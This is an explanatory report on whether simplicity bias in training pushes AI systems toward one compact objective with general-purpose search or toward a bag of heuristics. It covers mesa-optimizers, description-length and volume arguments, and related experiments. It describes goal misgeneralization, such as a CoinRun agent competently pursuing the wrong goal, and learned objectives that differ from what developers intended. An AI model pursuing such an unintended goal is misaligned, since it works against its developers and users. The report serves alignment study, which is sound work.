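# Does simplicity bias in training favor one compact objective over a bag of heuristics?

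## The question and the ideas it needs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training method to arrive at simple solutions when many different solutions fit the training data equally well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, ask whether this bias pushes training toward systems with a single goal. A system that behaves well in many situations might have one goal with a short description and work out how to achieve it in each situation. Or it might have many local rules, each adequate for its own kind of situation, and no overall goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the question its present form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, arguing that a system which searches for good actions is a compressed version of the long list of behaviors it produces.

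The answer matters because the two kinds of system can behave identically in familiar situations and differently in new ones. A system with one goal carries that goal and its competence into situations that were absent from training. A system of local rules has nothing comparable to carry over, so its behavior in those situations may serve no purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small example of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, mostly ignoring the coin. They consider this kind of failure potentially worse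 than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a capable system with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Researchers disagree about which of these failures to expect from very capable AI. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same tasks many times and split the errors into a consistent part (bias) and a scattered part (variance). In the models they tested, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, variance made up a larger share of the errors as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size varied by task. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But scattered errors are only indirect evidence about what is inside a model, since a planner with one fixed goal and unreliable reasoning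 would also produce them.

### Training, and why the data do not settle the result

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel on a screen, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this over several layers, and the final numbers represent a prediction or an action. The multipliers are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights and the network's layout together determine its policy, which is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A policy can also be an ordinary program that someone wrote.

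Nobody chooses the parameters of a large network one by one. Developers specify a measure of success and a procedure that adjusts the parameters to improve on it. In prediction tasks the measure is usually a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that suits agents acting in an environment, it is a reward, a score for what happens as a result of the agent's actions. The standard procedure is gradient descent. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

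$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the full list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η the step size. For example, a network might have a single parameter w that multiplies its input, and one training example with input 2 and correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope there is −16, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.6 and cuts the error to 0.64. Further steps bring w closer to 3. Training a real network repeats this over a very large number of examples. When training on a reward, the steps go uphill instead, using an estimate of how each parameter affects the expected reward.

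Fitting one parameter to one example leaves a single answer, but with many parameters there are usually many. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with a polynomial, a sum of terms in x, x², x³ and so on, each with an adjustable coefficient. If the data points lie on a straight line and the polynomial has enough terms, many settings of the coefficients produce curves that pass through every point exactly. Most of these curves swing wildly between the points. If the fitting procedure also penalizes the coefficients, more heavily for higher powers, it picks the straight line, which has the lowest penalty of the curves that fit. The polynomial can still produce the wilder curves if later data require them.

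A training method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. The penalty in Wilson's example is an explicit bias, but a bias can also come from the network's architecture or the training procedure without anyone intending it. Some bias is unavoidable because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, deductive logic does not force any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward solutions that are simple by some stated measure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes this preference among individual solutions from the older statistical advice to choose a small class of models. A very large network can represent very complicated functions and still tend to learn a simple one.

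In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show that networks that do about equally well on familiar data can behave very differently on new kinds of input. They trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the right label for every training example. One accepted any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other accepted only strings whose parentheses nest properly, so that none closes before it opens. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. The researchers then tried strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but do not nest. One cluster of networks accepted them and another rejected them. A third, small cluster judged them by the first symbol alone. That rule would have failed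 on the training data, so those networks had evidently not relied on it there.

Which rule a network learned depended partly on its random starting parameters and partly on the set-up. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks parameters toward zero, pushed two-layer networks toward the nesting rule but one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting. So even in this tiny problem, no single rule was "simplest" for all networks, and researchers have to measure which kinds of simplicity training favors in general.

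Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues hold that which goal a model learns in such cases depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. Better data can remove a particular ambiguity, but only if the designer has thought of the alternative goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents far more likely to go for it.

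### Description length

The alignment argument draws on a measure of simplicity from the theory of computation. The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. For example, a string of a million 7s can be produced by the one-line program "print 7 a million times", which takes up a few hundred bits. A string of digits from a million rolls of a fair ten-sided die almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, which takes about 3.3 million bits. This is because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of a million digits. Fewer than one such string in 100,000 has a program that saves even 20 bits.

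The result depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. Suppose a string has a short program in language B. Someone working in language A can write an interpreter for B, attach the B program to it and get the same string. The description in A is therefore longer by at most the length of the interpreter, which stays the same whatever the string is. The same holds in the other direction, so

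$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c,$$

where K stands for description length in each language and c does not depend on the string x. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, attaches two cautions to this theorem. For short strings it says little, because the constant can outweigh everything else. And no program can find the shortest description of every string, so in practice people work with upper bounds; Wilson uses the size of a trained network's compressed file. The first caution matters a good deal for goals. A constant of a few thousand bits is nothing beside a million random digits, but it could easily exceed the whole difference between two candidate goals, and then the choice of language decides which of them counts as simpler.

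A policy also has a description length, which is the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. This length depends only on the policy's behavior, and a system may produce that behavior with a much longer program.

### One agent and N games

An agent could be trained to play N video games by observing the screen and pressing buttons, with the score in each game as its reward. If it learned to score highly in all N, quite different policies could explain that.

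A heuristic is a rule that produces good behavior in a limited range of contexts without reference to a wider goal. "Jump when there is a gap one step ahead" is a heuristic for a platform game, and "move away from the nearest bright dot" might be one for a shooting game. Each works because of how its game is built, and neither refers to the score. A bag of heuristics is a policy made of many such rules, each active in its own contexts, with no single goal behind them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) applies the phrase to the way several language models add and subtract. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number being in a certain range, and together they produce most of the models' correct answers.

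A compact objective is one goal with a short description that steers behavior in every context. For the game-playing agent, it could be "make the number in the score display go up". To pursue this goal, the agent also needs to know how each game responds to its actions and have a way to turn the goal into a plan. General-purpose search is any procedure that can take many different goals and return a plan for the one it is given, whatever method it uses. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, stresses that such a procedure is retargetable. For example, a route-finder that can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan one to Sacramento. The search can rule out most possible plans without considering each one. A person planning a trip to the grocery store does this by finding a free hour first and then picking a store.

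In this report, a "heuristic" produces an action by itself. Programmers also use the word for hints that guide a search, such as "prefer routes that shorten the straight-line distance to the destination", but those hints work inside a procedure that has a goal.

Suppose the agent then plays game number N + 1. If it has the compact objective and can find out how the new game responds to its buttons, it can start planning for a high score. If it has a bag of heuristics, it will apply whichever rules match the new screen. Some may help, since jumping over gaps is useful in many platform games, but others may send the character into a wall. As in CoinRun, the agent may instead have a different compact objective that went along with a high score in all N games, such as "reach the right-hand edge", and pursue it competently.

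Systems somewhat like this agent exist. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a single model that learned to imitate human players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On games outside its training data, its success rates were up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes playing many games with one set of parameters from transferring to an unseen game, because games differ in their objectives and in what each action means. Neither achievement shows what kind of policy the model has learned, because good general-purpose vision and widely useful reflexes would also help with a new game.

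### A thermostat, a lookup table and a chess program

Three familiar devices illustrate the definitions and their limits. A useful test is how much of the system has to change when the goal changes.

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, note that a reactive rule ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") and a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting") describe it about equally briefly, so its behavior gives an observer little reason to prefer either description. Its internal workings favor the rule. It contains one rule and no search, so it counts as a heuristic, even though turning the dial gives it a new target. *Discovering Agents* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat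 would behave the same if the heater changed, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change. On this view, much of a simple device's goal-directedness lies in the process that created it. The paper treats reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions and the finished policy generally does not.

A lookup table for tic-tac-toe lists a good move for every position. With nine squares and three possible contents for each, 19,683 entries are more than enough. The table never loses, and an observer could sum up its play as "avoid losing, and win if possible". But each entry covers only one position, so the table is an extreme bag of heuristics. If the rules changed so that three in a row loses, practically the whole table would need rewriting, while a program that looks ahead through all possible continuations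 would need a change to one line. That short program could also have generated the original table, so the table's behavior has a small description length even though the table itself is long. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without looking ahead, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line.

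A chess program with stored openings combines both methods. It may read its first dozen moves from a table. After that it searches, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation that is often itself a collection of rules about material, king safety and pawns. If its owner wants it to lose as fast as possible, reversing the sign of the evaluation redirects the search at once, but the stored openings still supply sound moves. johnswentworth regards such stored solutions as a way to speed up a search, with little influence on where it leads. Lucius Bushnaq, in a reply, still counts them as heuristics. The program's search is also far from general purpose, since it can't be given a goal outside chess.

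The agent with N games could be mixed in the same ways. It might act on reflex in most situations and plan only when no reflex applies. Or it might plan constantly, using a single search procedure, but pursue a separate goal in each game, such as the coin in one, the exit in another, and the highest tower in a third. The second kind of agent has general-purpose search but no compact objective.

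## The argument that one objective is a shorter description than many rules

The case for expecting training to produce a compact objective has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doing well on a wide variety of tasks takes complicated behavior, with different actions in a very large number of situations.
2. When several policies fit the training data equally well, training tends to select a simple one.
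3. If the tasks are varied enough, one goal combined with general-purpose search is a simpler policy than a separate rule for every kind of situation.
4. Therefore, training on varied enough tasks tends to select a policy with one goal and general-purpose search.

Premise 1 is false for easy tasks. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, as Hubinger and colleagues note, so training doesn't have to produce anything more complex.

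The conclusion also follows only if "simple" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that any probability distribution over solutions can count as a simplicity bias, because it corresponds to a code in which likelier solutions have shorter descriptions. A solution with probability 1/8 has a 3-bit description, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a 10-bit description. If a training method produced one bag of heuristics half the time, that bag would have a 1-bit description in the code matching the method. Premise 2 would then be true by construction, and premise 3 would be false. So anyone making the argument has to choose a measure of simplicity in advance and show that both premises hold for it.

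### The 2019 statement

Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on an internal objective. They reason that some tasks require a very complex policy but training methods generally favor less complex ones, so training will tend to favor a compressed version of the complex policy, such as a mesa-optimizer. The network only has to store how to work out what to do, rather than what to do in each situation. If it can also discover the important features of its environment while it runs, it can leave out much of the background information it would otherwise have to store.

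"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that the saving in description length should be largest where the details of a task vary widely but its high-level features stay the same. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of board positions, but a single strategy, heuristic-guided search through possible continuations, works well from all of them. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise can only memorize its labels, because they follow no pattern.

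In the simplest example, a network receives a maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. If training includes only one maze, the network could store the correct list of turns. For a route with 10,000 junctions and two choices at each, that list takes up to 10,000 bits. A general path-finding program might take 2,000 bits, whatever the size of the maze. A training method with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze, despite having trained on only one. With 100 junctions, the list would take at most 100 bits and would be shorter than the program.

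The example depends on the network receiving the whole maze as input, so the network doesn't have to store the map that a search needs. The example also leaves out a third kind of policy. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, observes that the rule "stay against the left wall" gets through any maze without loops. This rule takes some detours, but it is probably shorter than a path-finding program, and it works in new mazes without planning. Premise 3 compares search with a long list of narrow rules, so it doesn't apply where one short rule covers all the cases.

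Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons for premise 2. A network has limited room, so training for high performance will tend to pack policies into it efficiently. Developers may also penalize complexity directly, for example by shrinking the weights. And a network's architecture may favor simple functions even without a penalty. They think a search for the shortest source code that solves a task could plausibly find a mesa-optimizer, but that the case is less clear for realistic training methods. Evolution, for example, selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so the brain's design is under pressure to be compressible. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so this source of pressure is absent.

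Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They consider this reasonable, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

If training does produce a goal, a preference for short descriptions would also affect which goal it is. Many goals fit the training data without matching the reward everywhere, as in CoinRun, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that several of them will usually be simpler than any goal that does match it. They give human evolution as an example. To care directly about spreading their genes, early humans would have needed an innate concept of DNA, since they couldn't learn about it from their senses. Food and pain are much simpler to specify because they relate directly to what people sense. So even if the argument is correct, the compact objective may not be the one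 the developers wanted.

### How many games it takes

A short calculation shows how much variety premise 3 needs. Suppose that an agent plays N games, and that a bag of heuristics takes h bits of rules for each game. An agent with one goal needs W bits for a model of how games work, S bits for a search procedure and G bits for the goal. Its policy is the shorter one when

$$W + S + G < N h.$$

Suppose the world model and the search together take 1,000,000 bits, the goal takes 50 bits, and the rules for each game take 2,000 bits. With 100 games, the rules take 200,000 bits, about a fifth of the length of the single-goal policy. With 1,000 games, they take 2,000,000 bits, about twice its length. The rules and the single-goal policy are equally long at just over 500 games (1,000,050 ÷ 2,000).

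Nearly all of this saving comes from reusing the world model and the search, rather than from the goal. If the goal were a hundred times longer, at 5,000 bits, the break-even point would move only from 500 games to about 503. A change of programming language that altered each total by a few thousand bits would also move it by only a few games.

The result is much more sensitive to what the agent must store about each game. In the calculation above, the single-goal agent finds out how a new game works by playing it, and stores nothing in advance. If it has to store w bits of facts per game, such as what each button does, the break-even point becomes

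$$N = \frac{W + S + G}{h - w}.$$

If w is 1,500 bits, the single-goal policy needs about 2,000 games to become the shorter description, and if w is 2,000 bits or more, it never does.

The calculation also assumes that each game needs completely different rules. If 1,000 games fell into ten types, and one set of rules were enough for each type, the rules would take 20,000 bits instead of 2,000,000. The bag of heuristics would then be about fifty times shorter than the single-goal policy.

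Some evidence suggests that trained networks make trades of this general kind. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total has a fixed part, which describes the model, and a part that grows with the number of examples, which makes up for the model's imperfect predictions. For example, a crude model might take 100 bits to describe and need another half a bit per example, while a better one takes 2,000 bits and needs a tenth of a bit per example. The better model gives the shorter total above 4,750 examples.

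They tested this on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set-up, the digit's color was an easy clue but usually a less reliable one than its shape. The networks relied on color when they had little training data and on shape when they had more. In another, the researchers added watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, but only if the network memorized many separate patterns. With enough data, the networks moved from shape to watermarks. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

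This supports the idea that networks adopt a solution with a long fixed description once there is enough data to justify it. But the experiments concern which visual features a classifier uses, and none of the networks needed a goal. The competing models also differed in accuracy, whereas both policies in the games example play well and differ only in description length. Marty and colleagues also estimated each model's description length from how quickly a network learns it, so "simple" in their results roughly means "easy for this kind of network to learn". A goal combined with general-purpose search might have a short program and still be hard to learn.

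They also suggest that pretraining, an earlier round of training on broad data, reduces the number of bits a complex solution must add, because the network already contains part of the necessary structure. If pretraining had supplied 900,000 of the 1,000,000 bits of machinery in the games example, the break-even point would fall to about 50 games. This holds only if pretraining did not also reduce the number of bits the rules must add.

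### The stronger version of August 2022

johnswentworth revived the argument in August 2022, with a different reason for premise 2. If a policy depends on fewer of a network's parameters, more of them are free to take any value. More of the network's possible settings then produce that policy, and training is more likely to find one of them. This property is parameter simplicity: how few parameters a solution ties down, or how much of the space of possible settings implements it. For instance, take a network of 1,000 parameters with 16 possible values each. A policy that fixes 100 of them leaves 16⁹⁰⁰ possible settings, while one that fixes 300 leaves 16⁷⁰⁰. The policy that fixes only 100 is therefore 16²⁰⁰ times as common.

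Varied training problems make generality useful, and he argues that compactness favors getting it from a few general parts instead of many specialized ones. He also gives a reason to expect the search itself to be general. Solving a problem usually means solving smaller problems along the way. For example, a route-finder can plan a trip to Seattle by first planning the leg to Sacramento. A search procedure that accepts any goal can call itself on each part of a problem, which takes less code than a separate procedure for each part.

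Efficient search also needs hints about where to look, and a long list of specialized hints would cancel the saving. johnswentworth replies that a system can generate hints in a general way, by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line to the exit, and its length suggests which directions to try first in the real maze. He also observes that hints tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, finding a free hour first helps a busy person plan either a workout or a trip to the grocery store. Both points support counting the search machinery once instead of once per game. Neither explains where the top-level goal comes from, because a procedure that accepts any goal doesn't specify one.

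In a reply that johnswentworth called very good and important, Thane Ruthenis added a reason that does not depend on compactness. Agents often face situations unlike any that came before, so they could not have memorized a good response. If failing in them is fatal, there is direct pressure toward general problem-solving.

Earlier that month, johnswentworth had extended the argument from search to values. He was discussing an imagined AI that a person rewards whenever it makes them smile. One proposal was that the AI would end up with many separate responses that had led to reward in training, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. johnswentworth answered that we can "probably rule out" such "a spread of situationally-activated computations" insofar as it is much less compact than a search with one or more simple objectives (quoted in Vendrov, 2022, *Gradient descent doesn't select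 for inner search*). He did not claim to know what the objective would be, since something other than smiles or reward might have fitted the training nearly as well. He also allowed for more than one objective. He roughly estimated that tens of simple drives generate all human values, and guessed that machine learning would produce fewer.

This goes well beyond the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues describe an incentive toward mesa-optimizers that grows with the strength of the simplicity bias. It also depends heavily on the words "insofar as". With the numbers in the games example, separate rules are more compact than a single objective for any agent that trains on fewer than 500 games.

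### Task diversity without a simplicity bias

Hubinger and colleagues have another argument for search, based on where optimization does the most good rather than on a preference for simplicity. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the remaining candidates, so picking the best of 1,024 policies takes 10 bits. Training can use its bits to tune the network's responses directly or to build a search procedure, which then does its own optimizing every time the network runs.

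In their model, an environment has N different instances, such as the agent's N games, and each requires a completely distinct policy. Training has P bits to spend in total. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits of optimization in each instance uses up f(x) of them. The rest go into direct tuning, which has to cover all N instances, so each gets an Nth of it. The search procedure can apply its full x bits to whichever instance comes up. The total for each instance is therefore

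$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no greater than P.

For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². The total is largest where its slope, 1 − 2x/N, is zero, which gives x = N/2. But x cannot go above 100, because building a 100-bit search already uses all 10,000 bits. The results, in bits per instance, are:

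| Number of instances (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Direct tuning | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing with ten instances, but with 200 or more it is best to devote all of training to search, because direct tuning spread over so many instances improves each very little. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to biology. Evolution has to fit a plant's responses to many environments in advance, so the responses stay simple, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out what to do on the spot.

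They call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that the instances need completely distinct policies. If 1,000 instances came in ten groups, and one policy worked for each group, training would have to split its tuning among only ten policies, and the best x would be 5 instead of 100. They concede that this makes N somewhat vague, since an environment can be divided into instances at several levels.

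The second assumption is that the instances are similar enough for one search procedure to work in all of them, since the effort needed to build it, f(x), does not depend on N. The break-even calculation rests on the same assumption, because W and S stay fixed as the number of games grows. Both models therefore describe tasks too different to share rules but similar enough to share a search procedure.

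The shape of f also matters. With f(x) = x², a little search takes almost no bits, so some search is worthwhile even in a narrow environment. But Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a large part of a search algorithm may need to be present before the algorithm improves performance at all. Suppose the first 9,000 bits achieve nothing on their own, so that f(x) = 9,000 + x² for any x above zero. The remaining 1,000 bits allow at most about 32 bits of search, which is worthwhile only above about 316 instances. At that point, the best policy switches abruptly from pure tuning to pure search.

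The model doesn't include a simplicity bias, so it would still hold if training had no simplicity bias of the right kind. But it doesn't include a goal either. The x bits of search count toward performance whatever the search aims at, as long as that aim leads to high reward in the instance at hand. The model therefore supports the part of the conclusion about search, but not the part about a single compact objective.

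### Attempts at a proof

Altair has outlined what a theorem behind the compression argument might look like. His thought experiment runs every policy of some general type in many environments and keeps only those that do well. Some of the survivors might be giant lookup tables, but a table needs an entry for every possible history of observations. With only two possible observations per step, there are more than a billion histories after 30 steps, so a limit on description length would exclude the tables. Altair hopes the remaining policies would contain something like a world model, a planner and a representation of values. Ideally, a theorem would give the minimum amount of such structure for a system of a certain size, running time and performance. As of 2024, he had neither a theorem nor a precise conjecture, because key terms such as "agent structure" still lacked definitions. He also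 left open the possibility that some policies perform perfectly with no agent structure.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a small result in this direction. It considers policies that are finite automata, machines that move between a limited number of internal states as they read their input. The environment keeps growing, bringing new situations and goals. A lookup table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on a default action, so in the long run its performance can grow no faster than that of a constant policy, one that always takes the same action. A policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy therefore can't be a lookup table, and its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops.

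A machine can have the loops the theorem requires without a goal or a search process. For example, a machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 has them. The theorem rules out memorization, but a bag of heuristics made of general rules could easily satisfy it.

### Where the objections apply

Few people dispute premise 1 for varied tasks, but it is unclear whether actual training is varied enough, in the right way, to pass the break-even point. Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many separate systems on narrow tasks.

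Vendrov mainly disputes premise 2, that training selects simple solutions. He accepts that the shortest program for a task is usually a search with a simple objective. But he doubts that gradient descent selects for short programs, and he argues that search takes computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy. A different objection is that even if training favors simple weights, simple weights do not imply a simple goal. This objection applies to the link between premises 2 and 3, where the meaning of "simple" may change.

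Premise 3 compares a single goal with a list of separate rules. Critics say this leaves out policies in between, such as a goal generator or a set of rules that share most of their mechanisms. A goal generator is a learned component that takes in the current situation and outputs the goal to pursue.

The last objection is that even if a single goal with general-purpose search were the simplest policy that fits the training data, training might never reach it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve performance, or nearly so.

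## Which kinds of simplicity training favors

Whether training favors simple solutions depends on how simplicity is measured, and researchers use many measures. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, how slowly the output varies with the input, how few parameters a model needs to learn the function, and Kolmogorov complexity. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. The argument for a compact objective requires that training favor policies with short descriptions, or at least that it favor simplicity by a measure close enough to description length that one goal with general-purpose search is still simpler than separate rules.

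### Counting the settings behind each function

The best-developed case for such a preference starts from parameter simplicity, on which johnswentworth also relied. The fewer parameters a policy constrains, the more parameter settings produce it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, connected this idea to description length. Their parameter-function map sends each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings that produce them than others do.

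A computer that runs 20-bit programs shows why functions with short descriptions could have more settings that produce them. Suppose the computer ignores any bits after a stop instruction. If a function has an 8-bit program, including the stop, the other 12 bits can be anything, so 4,096 of the roughly one million possible programs compute it. If a function needs 18 bits, only 2 bits are free, so 4 programs compute it. Each extra bit a function needs halves the number of programs that compute it. Someone who chose all 20 bits by tossing coins would get the 8-bit function about a thousand times as often as the 18-bit one.

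Parts of a neural network can become irrelevant, much like the code after a stop instruction in a program. Suppose a unit in a middle layer adds up 100 weighted inputs, and the weight that passes its result onward is zero. The 100 incoming weights can then take any values without changing the network's output.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a general bound on how often random inputs to a map produce a given output. For a network, it is

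$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K̃(f) approximates the function's description length. The constants a and b depend on the map from parameters to functions but not on f. If a were 1 and b were 0, a function with a 20-bit description would have a probability of at most about one in a million.

The bound applies only if the map itself has a short description and many inputs lead to the same output. It is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Even a map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not prove that a map is biased, so researchers have to test for bias separately.

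They used a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew random parameters up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function came up. From the distribution of these counts, they estimated that the functions' probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude. To approximate description length, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and measured how well the string compressed. The common functions all compressed well. Using another measure of complexity, they found a similar pattern in a larger network that labeled 1,000 photographs.

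These networks were untrained. To extend the result to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent is almost equally likely to reach any parameter setting that fits the data. If so, it will usually find functions that many settings produce, and those functions will be simple.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

The 2018 experiments did not show that the simplicity bias is what makes networks work well on new inputs, because researchers had no easy way to change the bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) provides one, which is to change the spread of a network's random starting weights. Its networks again have seven binary inputs, but they have ten layers and use a nonlinear function called tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the starting weights have a wide enough spread, such a network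 becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplicity bias is strong when the spread (standard deviation) is 1 and much weaker when it is 8.

Mingard and colleagues trained both the strongly and the weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made significantly fewer errors on the new inputs. The function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased networks typically learned something more complex than the target.

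The weaker bias was still enormous by ordinary standards. Even with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. It failed because complex functions are so much more numerous. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions with a description length of K bits, so each extra bit doubles their number. To keep complex functions from taking over, the bias has to halve the probability of each one at the same rate. In the networks with a spread of 1, it does:

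$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}.$$

A rough calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose the target has a 30-bit description and the network has trained on 64 yes-or-no labels. A function chosen at random matches all 64 labels about once in 2⁶⁴ times, so about 2⁵⁶ of the 2¹²⁰ functions with 120-bit descriptions fit. If each has a weight of 2⁻¹²⁰, their total weight is 2⁻⁶⁴, far below the target's 2⁻³⁰. Now suppose the bias is half as strong, so that a function with a K-bit description has a weight of 2^(−K/2). The target's weight is then 2⁻¹⁵, while the complex functions that fit have 2⁻⁶⁰ each and 2⁻⁴ in total. Training is now about 2,000 times as likely to find one of them as the target.

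The same reasoning applies to single-goal policies and bags of heuristics, because premise 3 compares a single-goal policy with one bag at a time. If a single-goal policy is 50 bits shorter than any bag of heuristics, a bias of the strong kind makes it 2⁵⁰ times as likely as each bag. But if 2⁶⁰ different bags fit the training data and only one single-goal policy does, training will still produce a bag about a thousand times as often as the single-goal policy. So the argument works only if the training data also rule out nearly all the bags.

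Both kinds of network, even the strongly biased kind, did badly on new inputs when the target function was too irregular to have a short description. Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Again, deeper networks and those with a wider spread of starting weights did worse on new images. These networks were too large for the full analysis, so the evidence here is that the pattern resembles the earlier results. Mingard and colleagues add that gradient descent may have useful biases of its own, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

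All these measurements concern the function a network computes, not the mechanism that computes it. A bias toward functions with short descriptions therefore can't favor a planner over a set of rules that gives the same answer to every input. Under the volume argument, training could still favor one over the other, because one mechanism may leave more parameters free, but that depends on how the network implements each mechanism, not on program length.

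### Whether gradient descent follows volume

The volume of a function is the share of parameter space that produces it. Two groups have tested whether volume explains which functions training finds, with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random parameters until a network fit its training data, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with a method from molecular physics. For many of the models they examined, most of the volume that fit the training data belonged to networks that did about as well as trained networks on new data, or better.

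Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used far more. Peleg and Hein used so few because drawing parameters at random quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, using 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each of which could only be +1 or −1.

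Even a network like this has far too many parameter settings to count, so Pakman and colleagues used a random walk to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk changes a few parameters at a time. It keeps a running estimate for each combination, raises that estimate a little with each visit, and tends to reject moves toward combinations with high estimates. When the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly right.

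The advantage of gradient descent over random choice generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the biases of gradient descent dominate when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data accumulate. This favors the volume argument, since large models train on vast amounts of data. But applying results from 600 small images to a language model, or to an agent whose own actions determine what data it sees, is a large extrapolation.

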